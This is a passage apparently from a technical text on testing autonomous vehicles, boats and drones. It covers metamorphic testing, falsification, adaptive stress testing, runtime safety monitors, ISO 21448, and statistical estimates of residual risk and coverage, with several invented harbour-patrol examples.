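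The Department recommends logging sensor readings, the system's internal representation of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. It calls this "cognitive instrumentation". The logs can help testers tell a coding error from poor training data or a faulty sensor. They can also reveal a weakness before it causes harm. Uber's car classified Elaine Herzberg in several ways before it hit her in Tempe. If it had done the same with other pedestrians on earlier drives, a tester could have found this by searching the logs for people whose classification kept changing.

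Testers also need to check what the logs record. On the XQ-58A, a log that recorded only "autonomy mode" would have shown the agent in control at times when it was not. Neural networks don't usually record reasons that a person can read, so a log may show a network's decision but not the reason for it.

### Comparing one run with another

Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody can say what the right output is. Someone who doesn't know the correct total of a column of figures can still add it from the top, then from the bottom, and check that the totals match. If they differ, at least one is wrong. Similarly, a tester runs the system in one situation, changes the situation in a known way, runs it again and checks that the two results are related as expected.

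*Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) applies this to cars that share sensor data. Let *D*(*s*) be the set of objects that the software detects in a scene *s*. If the tester inserts an object *e* into the scene, the software should detect everything it did before and the new object as well:

*D*(*s* with *e* added) = *D*(*s*) ∪ {*e*}.

Nobody has to label the original scene by hand, because the tester knows what the inserted object is and where it is. But if the software misses a pedestrian in both scenes, the relation still holds. The tester also has to allow for cases where the relation fails although the software is working properly, as may happen when an inserted lorry hides a cyclist.

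Researchers have used metamorphic testing on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, to find out whether a driverless car's computer could misinterpret sensor data and so fail to detect a pedestrian or an obstacle. They concluded that it could, and found critical errors in the software.

Relations about driving decisions are harder to get right. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), which combines metamorphic and differential testing, uses 11 of them. For example, a car should slow down when day changes to night, when it starts to rain, or when the tester adds a vehicle in front. If the car is steering to avoid an obstacle, adding other road users should not change its steering. These are sensible rules of thumb, but each has exceptions. A car already moving slowly through a car park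 may have no reason to slow down at night. If the tester adds a cyclist in the space the car was about to enter, the car should change its steering.

Metamorphic relations for testing self-driving software can also come from traffic law. *AutoMT* (2025) uses several agents based on large language models to turn traffic rules into relations and generate tests from them. Three specialists in metamorphic testing rated how well each relation matched its rule. The evaluation measures the share of changed scenes in which the software breaks a relation, and treats each break as a sign of unsafe driving. It also compares those results with the judgements of 15 licensed drivers, which is important because a relation may follow its traffic rule and still flag driving that most people consider safe. The panel is small, though, and the drivers can judge only what looks unsafe to them.

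Even a good relation can produce many false alarms when unsafe behaviour is rare. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 pairs of simulated transits, and 10 of the pairs contain a real failure. The relation flags all 10, but it also flags 2% of the other pairs. The tester then has about 210 alarms, of which fewer than one in twenty are real. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes over 17 hours. The tester can narrow the relation, perhaps by applying it only when the boat is moving fast in open water, but will then miss any failures that happen in other conditions.

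Differential testing spares the tester from writing a relation. The simplest method is to run the old and new versions of the software through the same simulated situations and look at where they differ. The tester still has to decide which version was right, if either. Agreement between the versions is less reassuring than it may seem, because Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Two versions from the same builder probably share even more mistakes.

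### What people should review

Nobody can watch 10,000 transits, so testers should use the automatic oracles to choose which ones a person sees. The harbourmaster could start with the runs that broke a constraint, then look at those that several other oracles flagged. He should also review some runs that only one oracle flagged, because each oracle can find things that the others miss. Reviewing recordings differs from exploratory testing, in which people choose and change the situations as they go.

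If the harbourmaster sees only flagged runs, he will never find behaviour that all the automatic oracles miss. For example, the boat might pass close to anchored yachts at a legal speed every night and rock them with its wake. There would be no collision, broken constraint or anomaly, and the old version may have done the same. He should also watch some unflagged transits, chosen at random. If he watches 300 and objects to none, the 3/*n* limit from performance testing gives 95% confidence that he would object to no more than about 1% of the unflagged transits. This assumes that he notices what is wrong when he sees it and that the recording shows enough for him to judge.

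## Automated search for failures

The harbour searchers cannot try every combination of conditions, even with a simulator that runs thousands of transits a night. Engineers therefore often let a program choose the next transits based on the results so far.

### Turning a requirement into a number

In falsification, testers search for a run of the system that violates a stated property. They usually treat this as an optimisation problem. They write a formula that gives every run a number, called its robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. A program then looks for the conditions that make the robustness as low as possible.

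For the patrol boat, let *d*(*t*) be the distance in metres to the nearest other vessel at time *t*. The robustness of a transit is

ρ = min *d*(*t*) − 50,

with the minimum taken over the whole transit. The table shows three successive runs from an invented search, in which the program changes only the time at which a yacht sets off across the boat's route.

| Run | Yacht sets off after | Closest approach | Robustness |
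|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 seconds | 140 m | 90 |
| 2 | 100 seconds | 95 m | 45 |
| 3 | 80 seconds | 44 m | −6 |

The number fell in the second run, so the program moved the yacht earlier again and found a violation. If each run had returned only "pass" or "fail", the program would have had no basis for continuing in that direction, because the first two runs both passed.

*ARCH-COMP 2021* (Ernst, 2021) reports on a competition with a category for falsification. The task is to find starting conditions and inputs, within given limits, that make a model violate a requirement. The inputs can vary over time. In the harbour, this would let the program steer the yacht throughout the transit instead of only choosing when it sets off.

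The competition's requirements are written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. Engineers use fixed rules to convert each requirement into a number, called robustness. For "always" they take the lowest value over the period, and for "at some time" the highest. For "and" they take the lower of two values, and for "or" the higher. In slides on the method, the Toyota Research Institute of North America gives the example of a signal that must reach 10 within two time units whenever it falls to −10. Two signals both meet this requirement, but one has a robustness of 5 and the other 0.5, so a small disturbance could make the second violate it.

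Suppose the harbour authority requires that whenever the boat is in the ferry lane, it must reach 2 knots at some time in the next 30 seconds. This is the same as saying that at every moment, either the boat is outside the lane or it reaches 2 knots in time. Let *e*(*t*) be how many metres the boat is inside the lane, with negative values outside it, and let *v*(*t*) be its speed in knots. The robustness is the lowest value over the transit of

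max(−*e*(*t*), max *v*(*u*) − 2),

where *u* runs from *t* to 30 seconds later. If the boat stalls 40 metres inside the lane and stays below half a knot, the value is the higher of −40 and about −1.5, so the run violates the rule.

Combining a score in metres with one in knots can make a search less effective. Suppose the testers combine the lane rule with the 50-metre rule by taking the lower of the two scores. A boat that crosses the lane at a steady 6 knots scores 4 on the lane rule. The combined score would stay at 4 while a yacht's closest approach fell from 150 metres to 54, so the program could not use that change to guide its search. Testers can reduce this problem by rescaling the scores to cover similar ranges.

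A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse failure, either. When the boat steers through the middle of the 80-metre gap between a tug and its barge, it hits the towline but scores only −10, because it is 40 metres from each vessel. Passing 5 metres from an empty moored dinghy scores −45. Testers should therefore keep every violation the program finds and judge the harm separately from the score.

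Testers also have to decide which violations the patrol boat could have avoided. The Toyota slides warn that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement without an "unless", since another driver may be trying to cause a crash. A search program that can steer the yacht freely may ram the patrol boat at its berth. Testers can limit how fast the yacht moves and turns, but limits that are too strict will exclude clumsy sailing that the patrol boat should be able to handle.

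A search program that tries only small changes can get stuck. It may find a departure time at which the yacht passes 62 metres away and any small change increases the distance, although a very different time would produce a violation. Search programs therefore mix small changes with jumps to untried conditions. They need only the simulator's output, so testers can use them on software they cannot inspect. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews algorithms for this kind of testing.

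### Looking for likely failures

A falsification program may find a collision that requires a combination of unlikely events, such as a freak wave and a radar fault. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way to reach a failure.

The method treats the search as a sequential decision problem. At each step of a simulated run, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust, an error in a radar reading or a turn by the yacht. The simulator computes the result, and the program chooses again. Early choices affect what later ones can do. For example, a yacht that turns towards the boat in the second minute may be able to block it in the fifth.

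The program learns from rewards. In a simple version, the reward at each step is

- log *P*(*a*), where *P*(*a*) is the probability of the chosen disturbance *a*, while the run continues;
- 0 when the run reaches a failure;
- −α if the run ends without a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total is the most likely one. Suppose the boat hits a yacht in two runs, once after a radar error that has a probability of one in a million and once after three ordinary disturbances that each have a probability of 0.05. If everything else in the two runs is equally likely, the radar error contributes ln 10⁻⁶ = −13.8 and the three disturbances contribute 3 ln 0.05 = −9.0. The program would favour the run with the three disturbances, which is 125 times as likely.

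The penalty α has to be large. If it were only 5, an uneventful run could score about −5, and the program would score higher by avoiding failures. Testers can also make the penalty grow with how far a run was from failure, which guides the program in the same way as in falsification.

Researchers used the method on the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which tells pilots how to manoeuvre when aircraft come too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the older TCAS. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) notes that TCAS had performed very well but would produce many more nuisance alerts as air traffic became denser.

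The target failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The simulator contained models of the sensors, aircraft and pilots, which made it awkward to control every disturbance directly. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the program instead chose seeds for the simulator's random number generators. A seed is a starting value that fixes the numbers that follow, so the same seeds reproduce the same encounter. The reward included the log of the probability of each step, and α, the penalty for a run without a near collision, was infinite, so any run with one scored higher than any run without.

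The team obtained several ACAS X prototypes and searched for the most likely near collisions in encounters involving two or three aircraft. It also combined the search with differential testing against TCAS, which helps with Toyota's "unless what?" question. If TCAS keeps the aircraft apart in an encounter where the newer ACAS X doesn't, the near collision was avoidable.

The team reported its results to the ACAS X developers, who could use them while still working on the design. The results don't provide a failure rate, because the program was designed to search for failures. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) treats estimating the probability of failure as a separate technique from falsification.

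The simulator's assumptions determine which failures count as "most likely". If its designers assume that yachtsmen hardly ever turn without warning, the program will rank collisions that involve sudden turns far down the list, even for a harbour where such turns are common.

### Searching where behaviour changes

A programme may want to know where the boat's behaviour changes as well as where it fails. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, searches for such places, called performance boundaries. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) defines a performance boundary as a place where a small change in conditions produces a large change in performance. For example, moving an obstacle slightly may make an underwater vehicle fail a mission it would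 otherwise complete.

Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, his doctoral dissertation, argues that testers learn little from conditions in which a vehicle is almost sure to succeed or almost sure to fail. He adds that testing only the worst conditions can miss boundaries elsewhere. His method doesn't require a robustness formula. Testers list the conditions to vary and the outcomes that matter, such as whether the vehicle completed its mission and whether it broke a safety rule. RAPT then works as follows:

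1. It simulates a batch of randomly chosen runs and records their outcomes.
2. It proposes a large number of new runs at random.
3. It estimates how informative each proposed run would be, using the outcomes of nearby runs.
4. It simulates the most informative ones, adds the results to the record and returns to step 2 until it has used up its allowance of runs.
5. It groups the runs by outcome and pairs each with the nearest run that had a different outcome. If the two are close enough, they form a boundary pair.

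For step 3, one version uses the formula

information = *u*^*g* · *d*^*v*.

Here *u* is the share of pairs of nearest runs that had different outcomes, and *d* is the average distance to those runs after the program has rescaled every condition to between 0 and 1. Testers choose the powers *g* and *v*. A larger *g* concentrates the search on known boundaries, and a larger *v* sends it into unexplored areas. This invented example uses the five nearest runs and sets both powers to 1.

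| Proposed run | Outcomes of nearest runs | *u* | *d* | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 pass, 2 fail | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| B | 4 pass, 1 fail | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| C | 5 pass | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The program would choose B first, because its neighbours disagree less than A's but are twice as far away. C scores zero however far away its neighbours are, so the program can easily miss a small failure region that falls between the initial runs. A larger first batch reduces this risk but uses more of the allowance.

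Mullins measured the method's efficiency on mathematical functions with known boundaries. With three inputs, it needed 12,100 samples to cover 90% of the boundaries, while sampling evenly across the whole space needed 26,200. An earlier version, which fits a statistical surface to the results and searches for places where it is steep and uncertain, needed 21,300. With two inputs, the method reached the same coverage with fewer than 1,000 samples, so adding a third input increased the number of samples needed more than tenfold.

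Conditions that have no effect also make the search harder. When Mullins added several such conditions to the three-input function, the basic method soon did no better than even spacing. He mostly solved this by estimating how much each condition matters and narrowing the range of those that matter little.

The gain was smaller on a simulated underwater vehicle with 18 varying conditions. The vehicle had to survey three areas, surface in a fourth during a time window to transmit data, avoid obstacles and a no-go area, and return home before its battery ran out. Mullins collected about 850,000 valid runs with even spacing and slightly more with his method. His method's runs were on average about 10% closer to a boundary, and it found at least 50% more examples of the less common kinds of boundary. He had given the vehicle poor decision-making so that it would fail in many ways. Boundaries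 would probably be harder to find in a vehicle that was nearly ready for service.

A boundary pair can still help engineers diagnose a problem. In one pair, shortening the transmission window turned a safe but incomplete mission into a complete but unsafe one. The vehicle gave up sooner on getting round a barrier, saved energy and finished its tasks. But it later got trapped between the barriers and the no-go area, and when its battery ran low, it went through the no-go area to get home. An engineer looking only at the unsafe run might not have suspected the transmission window.

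### Malformed messages

Testers can also search the messages that the parts of a robot send each other. On the patrol boat, the radar software might send the steering software the range, bearing and speed of each nearby vessel. Robustness testing is negative testing of these messages: a program inserts values such as a negative range or a bearing of 400 degrees and checks whether the receiving software crashes, freezes or gives an impossible command. (Robustness here means coping with bad inputs, not the number used in falsification.)

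If a message has 20 fields and the testers have 10 unusual values for each, they can try every value separately in 200 runs. Trying every combination of values for every pair of fields takes another 19,000 runs, which is still practical if each run takes a second. When a message with several unusual values causes a failure, the program can restore the fields one at a time to identify which ones contribute to it.

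An implicit oracle is enough to catch a crash or a freeze. Findings that look artificial can still matter. For example, a working radar doesn't report negative ranges, but a damaged one might, and a range check usually takes little work to add.

### A program that learns to break rules

AITester, described in *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sartaj, Muqeet and colleagues, 2024), tests drone software through sequences of ordinary commands. Testers give it a diagram of the drone's flight states, such as climbing and landing, and rules for how the drone should behave in each. A program trained by trial and error then chooses the commands. It receives rewards for commands that suit the current state and for every rule the drone breaks as a result.

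Sartaj and colleagues tried AITester on a simulation of ArduCopter, a widely used open-source autopilot. After 1,000 training flights, they ran 100 test flights with AITester and 100 with random commands. AITester produced 34,228 rule violations and random commands produced 12,574. These totals exaggerate the difference, because the tool checks the rules repeatedly during a flight, and a drone that breaks one rule for five seconds can produce ten violations. If each rule counts only once per flight state, AITester found 28 violations and random testing found 19.

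Nobody traced these violations to their causes, so it is unclear how many were faults in ArduCopter. Some of the rules look doubtful. One requires the drone's roll angle to be between 0 and 5 degrees while it holds its position. A drone that leans one degree the other way to counter a breeze would break the rule as written.

The researchers also compared AITester with an earlier tool on the displays of a drone's ground control station. AITester got the displays to violate all 30 rules and the earlier tool 24, but both sets of violations led to the same four types of fault, all real and worth finding. In one of them, the needle of an airspeed indicator pointed to 240 knots while the number beside it was about 44. The results are good evidence that AITester causes more rule violations than random commands do, but weak evidence that it finds more faults.

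### When the simulator is wrong

The main objection to automated search is that the failures it finds may be artefacts of the simulator, and engineers could spend weeks fixing problems the real boat doesn't have. This is more likely with automated search than with random testing, because a search program concentrates on whatever produces failures. If the simulated radar wrongly loses every vessel at a bearing of exactly 90 degrees, the error will seldom affect random transits, but a falsification program may put a yacht at that bearing in every run. This resembles specification gaming, because the search program exploits a mistake in the simulator.

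Roboticists call the difference between simulation and reality the "reality gap", and Mullins considers it a major issue for his method. One possible check is to repeat a failure in another simulator, since two simulators built separately may not share the same mistake. However, he notes that this doubles the work of connecting the vehicle's software. Testers can also alternate between simulated and real runs to learn where the simulator is reliable, but this is less useful to a tester who has only one chance on the range.

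Mullins and his team tested their results in November 2017 by replaying simulated scenarios with a torpedo-shaped underwater vehicle, about 1.5 metres long, at the US Navy's range at Keyport, Washington. Beforehand, they measured the vehicle's drag, speed and battery use in Chesapeake Bay, adjusted the simulator to match, and simulated about 120,000 scenarios. The range allowed only 24 runs in the water, so they chose five boundary pairs to replay. They also simulated about 2,000 slight variations of each chosen scenario, which revealed other boundaries nearby that the vehicle might cross by accident.

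In the water, the currents had almost no relationship to the tide data in the simulator, and the vehicle travelled at a different speed from the simulated one. The results were as follows:

| Boundary pair | What changes across the boundary | Result in the water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the vehicle enters a no-go area near a waypoint | As predicted |
| 2 | Whether it abandons a waypoint close to a no-go area | As predicted, but the rest of the route differed |
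| 3 | Whether it leaves the survey early to transmit data | Appeared after the team adjusted the scenarios |
| 4 | Whether it resumes the survey after transmitting | Appeared after an adjustment, though the vehicle turned back earlier than predicted |
| 5 | Whether transmitting first leaves enough energy to finish | As predicted, in a single run of each scenario because of bad weather |

Mullins concludes that the trials validated the simulation, since the vehicle showed all the behaviours the team was looking for. This seems fair for the software's decisions. But the team had chosen pairs partly because they looked reproducible, and adjusting a scenario until the expected change appears is a weaker test than predicting it. The vehicle also had no sonar that could detect obstacles, so the team replaced the obstacles with no-go areas that existed only in software, which a simulated sonar detected.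 The replay therefore provided no evidence about perception failures, such as mistaking a tug and barge for unrelated vessels.

Boundary pairs are unusually hard to replay, because small differences can push both runs onto the same side of the boundary. Testers who only want to confirm a failure should choose a case well inside the failure region. If the simulated patrol boat hits towlines between 60 and 110 metres long, they should try a real towline of about 85 metres. If the real boat avoids it, they should check that the wind, light and traffic matched the simulation before they call the failure an artefact of the simulation.

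The Keyport team had studied its vehicle carefully, but the currents still surprised them. A general claim that a simulator is accurate is therefore not much use. For each important failure, testers should ask which parts of the simulation it depends on and check those. If the boat hits a towline in simulation because its radar doesn't detect wet rope, testers can measure the real radar's response to wet rope without putting a boat near a tug.

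None of these checks will reveal a failure that the simulator cannot produce, such as hitting a towline when the simulated barges never have one. Finding those failures still requires exploratory trials in the real harbour.

### Monitors that take control

Replaying a dangerous failure could injure someone or destroy the vehicle. A runtime monitor can reduce this risk by taking over when the vehicle is about to do something unsafe. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes one for uncrewed aircraft, the Watchdog, which is part of a test system called Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments (TACE).

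Before a flight, the test director sets the safety limits and decides what should happen if the aircraft breaks one. During the flight, the Watchdog checks the aircraft's reported position and condition. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the Watchdog disconnects the autonomy software from the autopilot and gives the autopilot commands itself. It might send the aircraft to circle at a safe point while the director decides whether to continue. A human operator can also take control by radio.

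The team tried the Watchdog on small aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California, in ten scenarios of increasing difficulty. These covered loss of the radio link, flying outside a permitted area, exceeding the aircraft's limits (such as its maximum bank angle) and getting too close to another aircraft. In one scenario, two aircraft searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it, the other flew over to help and came too close to the first. The Watchdog made both abandon the task and sent them to separate places.

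The trials showed that the Watchdog could intervene in planned situations, but not how often it would miss a danger or interrupt a safe flight. Tate's objection that monitors add complexity and need their own tests also applies. The engineers partly addressed this by running the Watchdog on a separate processor, so that a crash in the autonomy software would not disable it. But the Watchdog relies on data from the aircraft, so it may not detect a problem if the aircraft reports the wrong position.

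A monitor can also hide unsafe behaviour from testers. The patrol boat's monitor might have to take control when the boat is 60 metres from another vessel, to leave room for stopping. The boat would then rarely break the 50-metre rule in a live trial, even if its software was steering straight for a towline. Searchers should investigate every takeover, and the port authority should not count a transit with a takeover as clean. Searchers can also start a simulation from the boat's recorded position and speed to estimate what it would have done without the monitor.

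TACE can also supply simulated vehicles to a real aircraft in flight. With a simulated tug and barge, the searchers could let the patrol boat continue through the gap without endangering anyone. But the boat's radar and cameras would not be used to detect the tow, so the searchers still need a real barge, and a monitor that can stop the boat in time, to test whether the boat can recognise a tow.

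## When a search can stop

A team has spent ten nights searching for unintended behaviour in a harbour patrol boat and has found nothing new since the sixth. They can't tell from their log whether the boat is sound or they have run out of ideas.

A performance test avoids this problem because it ends after a planned number of transits and its result has a known margin of error. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, writes that people who search software for security holes mostly decide when to stop by experience and guesswork. Some automated searches stop making progress after a few hours, while others keep finding things for days. Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that however long such a search runs without finding a vulnerability, nobody can claim with any confidence that none exists. Searchers can sometimes support a weaker claim, such as how likely the next run is to reveal something new.

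The builder can also test the search by secretly planting faults, say ten, in a copy of the boat's software. If the searchers find only three, their failure to find real faults is weak evidence that there are none. Finding nine would be more reassuring, although planted faults may be easier to find than those the builder never thought of.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is an international standard for road vehicles that rely on sensors and complex software to perceive their surroundings. ISO (2022) wrote it because such vehicles can behave dangerously even when every part is working, a problem its older standard on faults doesn't address. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but leaves out cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

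ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. Until somebody thinks of such a sign or drives past one, the scenario is unknown and hazardous. When a tester finds it, it becomes known and hazardous, and if engineers correct the software, it becomes known and not hazardous. The fourth category contains scenarios that are unknown and not hazardous. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, note that the risk of a category depends not only on how many scenarios it contains but also on how often they occur and how much harm they do.

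Engineers evaluate known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. They can test known scenarios directly and estimate their risk. For unknown scenarios, they have to show "with sufficient confidence" that the residual risk meets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of accidents per kilometre. Under the standard, evidence can come from long-term fleet tests, exploratory driving on real roads, and tests that vary conditions randomly or systematically. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating residual risk, but finds no method in the standard for measuring how many hazardous scenarios exist or how completely the tests cover the real world.

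An annex to the standard works through the case of a car that brakes for no reason. As Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain, it limits the rate of such braking to the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers. To pass, the car must drive a distance of

−ln α / *A*

without any unintended braking. *A* is the highest acceptable rate per kilometre, and α is the largest acceptable chance of passing a car that exceeds it. This is the zero-failure bound with kilometres in place of transits. If, for illustration, human drivers had one rear-end collision every 400,000 kilometres and α were 5%, the car would have to drive about 1.2 million kilometres.

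Most unintended braking harms nobody, so engineers can justify a higher limit. Suppose another car is close behind on one occasion in five, and its driver fails to stop on a quarter of those occasions. One unintended braking in twenty then causes a collision, so the acceptable rate is twenty times higher and the distance falls to 60,000 kilometres. Engineers need evidence for both fractions, which may differ from one system to another.

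This test counts unintended braking whatever the cause, so it provides evidence about triggers nobody has thought of. Like the boat's trial, it assumes independent events, a constant rate and representative conditions. Engineers do the calculation separately for each hazardous behaviour on a list, so it provides no evidence about unlisted behaviour.

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the driving distance, including simulation, Bayesian statistics and routes with more difficult situations. They found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all of them and concluded that none could fully replace road testing. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. But their conclusion is more credible because the car-parts maker Continental, which funded the work, would presumably have preferred the opposite one.

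### Estimating what remains

Ecologists who survey a rainforest have much the same problem as the harbour searchers, because their samples miss many of the rare species. Böhme applied the ecologists' methods to software testing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species.

Suppose the searchers make 200 runs, and 12 kinds of anomaly each appear in exactly one of them. The Good-Turing estimate of the number of new kinds in the next run is

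12 / 200 = 0.06.

Any of the 200 runs, had it come last, would have revealed a new kind of anomaly only if it contained a kind that appears in no other run. There are 12 such kinds in the 200 runs, an average of 0.06 per run, so the next run should reveal about 0.06 new kinds. At ten runs a night, the searchers can expect a new kind roughly every second night, so they have good reason to continue. The estimate is rough, because chance could easily have produced 7 or 18 such kinds instead of 12.

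The method can also help when a search has found no failures. The searchers sort every run by what the boat did, for example "slowed down, then passed behind the ferry". If 12 of the 200 runs show behaviour that no other run shows, the next run has about a 6% chance of showing new behaviour. Any dangerous behaviour would also be new, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats this figure as an upper limit on the probability that the next run exposes an error. The limit holds only if the categories are fine enough to separate dangerous behaviour from safe.

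The Good-Turing estimate assumes that all the runs, including the next one, come from the same distribution. Searchers break this assumption whenever they follow up a finding. If they repeat each odd run to confirm it, every kind of anomaly will appear at least twice. The estimate will then fall to zero, although they have learned nothing about the kinds they haven't seen. They should leave confirmation runs out of the count. They also need a new estimate if they switch from testing in fog to testing in heavy traffic.

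Böhme checked the method by running an automated tool on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The tool chose inputs partly on the basis of earlier results, which violates the assumption, but the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the runs accumulated. These results are encouraging for large searches in a simulator, but they give much weaker support to an estimate from 200 runs on the water.

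Capture-recapture, which biologists use to count fish, estimates the total number of faults. Two teams search the same version of the software without consulting each other. Team A finds 20 faults and team B finds 15, with 10 in common. Team A therefore found two thirds of the faults that team B found. If it also found two thirds of all the faults, the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The teams have found 25 different faults, so about five remain. The estimated total would have been 37.5 with 8 faults in common and 25 with 12.

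The calculation assumes that the faults one team finds are no easier than average for the other team to find. Suppose instead that the software has 10 obvious faults, which both teams are sure to find, and 100 obscure ones, of which team A finds 10% and team B 5%. On average, team A will find 20 faults and team B 15, with 10 or 11 in common. The formula will give a total of about 30, but the software has 110. If the teams divide up the work, with one testing bad weather and the other heavy traffic, they will have few faults in common and the estimate will be too high.

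### Turning a search into a failure rate

Neither estimate gives the failure rate in service, and the share of search runs that fail usually exaggerates it.

Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight, which is the probability of its situation in use divided by its probability in the search. With *w(s)* for the first probability, *g(s)* for the second and *n* search runs, the estimated failure rate is

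(1/*n*) Σ *w(s)*/*g(s)*,

with the sum taken over the runs that failed. This invented example has 200 search transits.

| Situation | Share of service transits | Share of search transits | Weight | Failures in the search | Contribution to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tug towing a barge | 0.4% | 25% | 0.016 | 50 of 50 | 0.40% |
| Rowing crew after dusk | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001 | 20 of 20 | 0.01% |
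| Everything else | 99.59% | 65% | 1.53 | 0 of 130 | 0% |

The boat failed on 35% of search transits, but its estimated failure rate in service is 0.41%. A single failure in the last row would have added 0.77 percentage points to that estimate, nearly tripling it. A search with few ordinary transits can estimate how much tows contribute to the failure rate, but not the overall rate.

The method also needs both probabilities. If tows are twice as common in the harbour as the authority believes, their true contribution is twice as large as calculated. If a searcher picks situations on a hunch, nobody can calculate the weights, because nobody knows how likely she was to pick each one. A program that chooses situations at random can record the probabilities it used, even if it changes them as it learns. O'Kelly et al. (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*,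 used this adaptive form of importance sampling to estimate the accident probability of a complete driving system on a simulated highway. It was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random sampling, but the result still depends on the accuracy of their model of normal traffic, which faster sampling doesn't improve.

Car makers could improve such models with data from customers' cars. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, propose to describe each drive as a series of manoeuvres, fit curves to the vehicles' movements and calculate how often each scenario occurs. They had not yet decided how to represent conditions that occur together, which matters because multiplying their separate frequencies can give the wrong answer. If rowing crews stay ashore in fog, for example, the boat will meet a crew in fog much less often than the product of the two frequencies suggests.

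### What coverage can and can't show

Many programmes stop testing when they reach a coverage target, which is the share of items on some list that the tests must exercise. The table compares several coverage measures, with invented examples from the harbour.

| Measure | What full coverage means | What the tests could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | The tests have run every statement or branch | The tracking code runs on every transit but never meets a tow |
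| Combination coverage | Every pair of listed settings has occurred together | Failures that need three settings at once |
| Scenario coverage | Every listed kind of scenario has occurred | A towline longer than any the testers tried |
| Hazard coverage | Every loss scenario in the hazard analysis has a test | Hazards the analysts didn't list |
| Sample coverage (1 minus the Good-Turing estimate, when each run shows one kind of behaviour) | The next run is almost sure to show familiar behaviour | Behaviour that is very rare but deadly |

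Low coverage is a useful warning, since a test can't reveal a fault in code it never runs, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that few faults remain. A faulty statement causes a failure only with certain inputs, and coverage doesn't measure missing code, such as a rule for swimmers that the programmers forgot to write. It is also hard to tell how much coverage itself helps testers find faults, because larger sets of tests tend to both cover more code and find more faults. A fair comparison needs sets of the same size that differ in coverage.

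A coverage percentage can mislead. Böhme points out that some branches of a program may be impossible to reach, so a search that has covered 60% of them may have covered all it can. Engineers have no complete list of driving scenarios from which to calculate a percentage. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios and compared what they covered, including road layout, traffic signs, roadworks, moving objects and weather. They found that the methods concentrated on moving objects, and concluded that the resulting scenarios did not meet the requirements of ISO 21448.

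Coverage also becomes less informative once builders start fixing whatever the tests find. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call this the "pesticide paradox". After enough rounds of fixes, the software passes every test in the set but may still fail in situations that differ only slightly from them.

### When surprises are too numerous to find

Even a good search may never find most of the failures. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a billion-mile test of a self-driving car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, the testers will see each about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each appears only once in 100 billion miles, so the testers will see about 1% of them. After they fix those, the car will still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

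The testers would record about 1,000 surprises in either case. If there were 100 kinds, hardly any would appear only once, but if there were 100,000, about 990 would. The Good-Turing estimate in the second case would be 990 new kinds per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles. A programme that records the kind of each surprise can therefore find out whether fixing them one at a time is working.

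Koopman's numbers are hypothetical. He suggests that real driving has a "heavy tail", in which rare events are so numerous that their combined risk is large, but he put a question mark after the term on his slide. It also matters how many surprises one design change can remove. Slowing down for anything it cannot identify may let a car cope with thousands of strange objects, which would then belong to a single failure region.

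For that to work, the car has to notice that it cannot identify the object. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman warns that machine-learning systems are often overconfident in unfamiliar situations. He adds that a surprise may be a new combination of ordinary things. A car can drive on from a stop sign on a fixed post once the way is clear, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, it has to wait until the worker turns it round. A car that recognises both the sign and the person may not detect anything unfamiliar.

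A car can be safe enough to use even if there are many kinds of unexpected situations it hasn't yet met. Waymo's injury figures suggest that its fleet already injures fewer people than human drivers do. Koopman agrees that the question is whether people will accept the remaining risk, but he thinks robotaxis are at least a decade from that point, if they ever reach it. He also argues that current services depend on remote staff who help the cars with unfamiliar situations.

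### Monitoring after release

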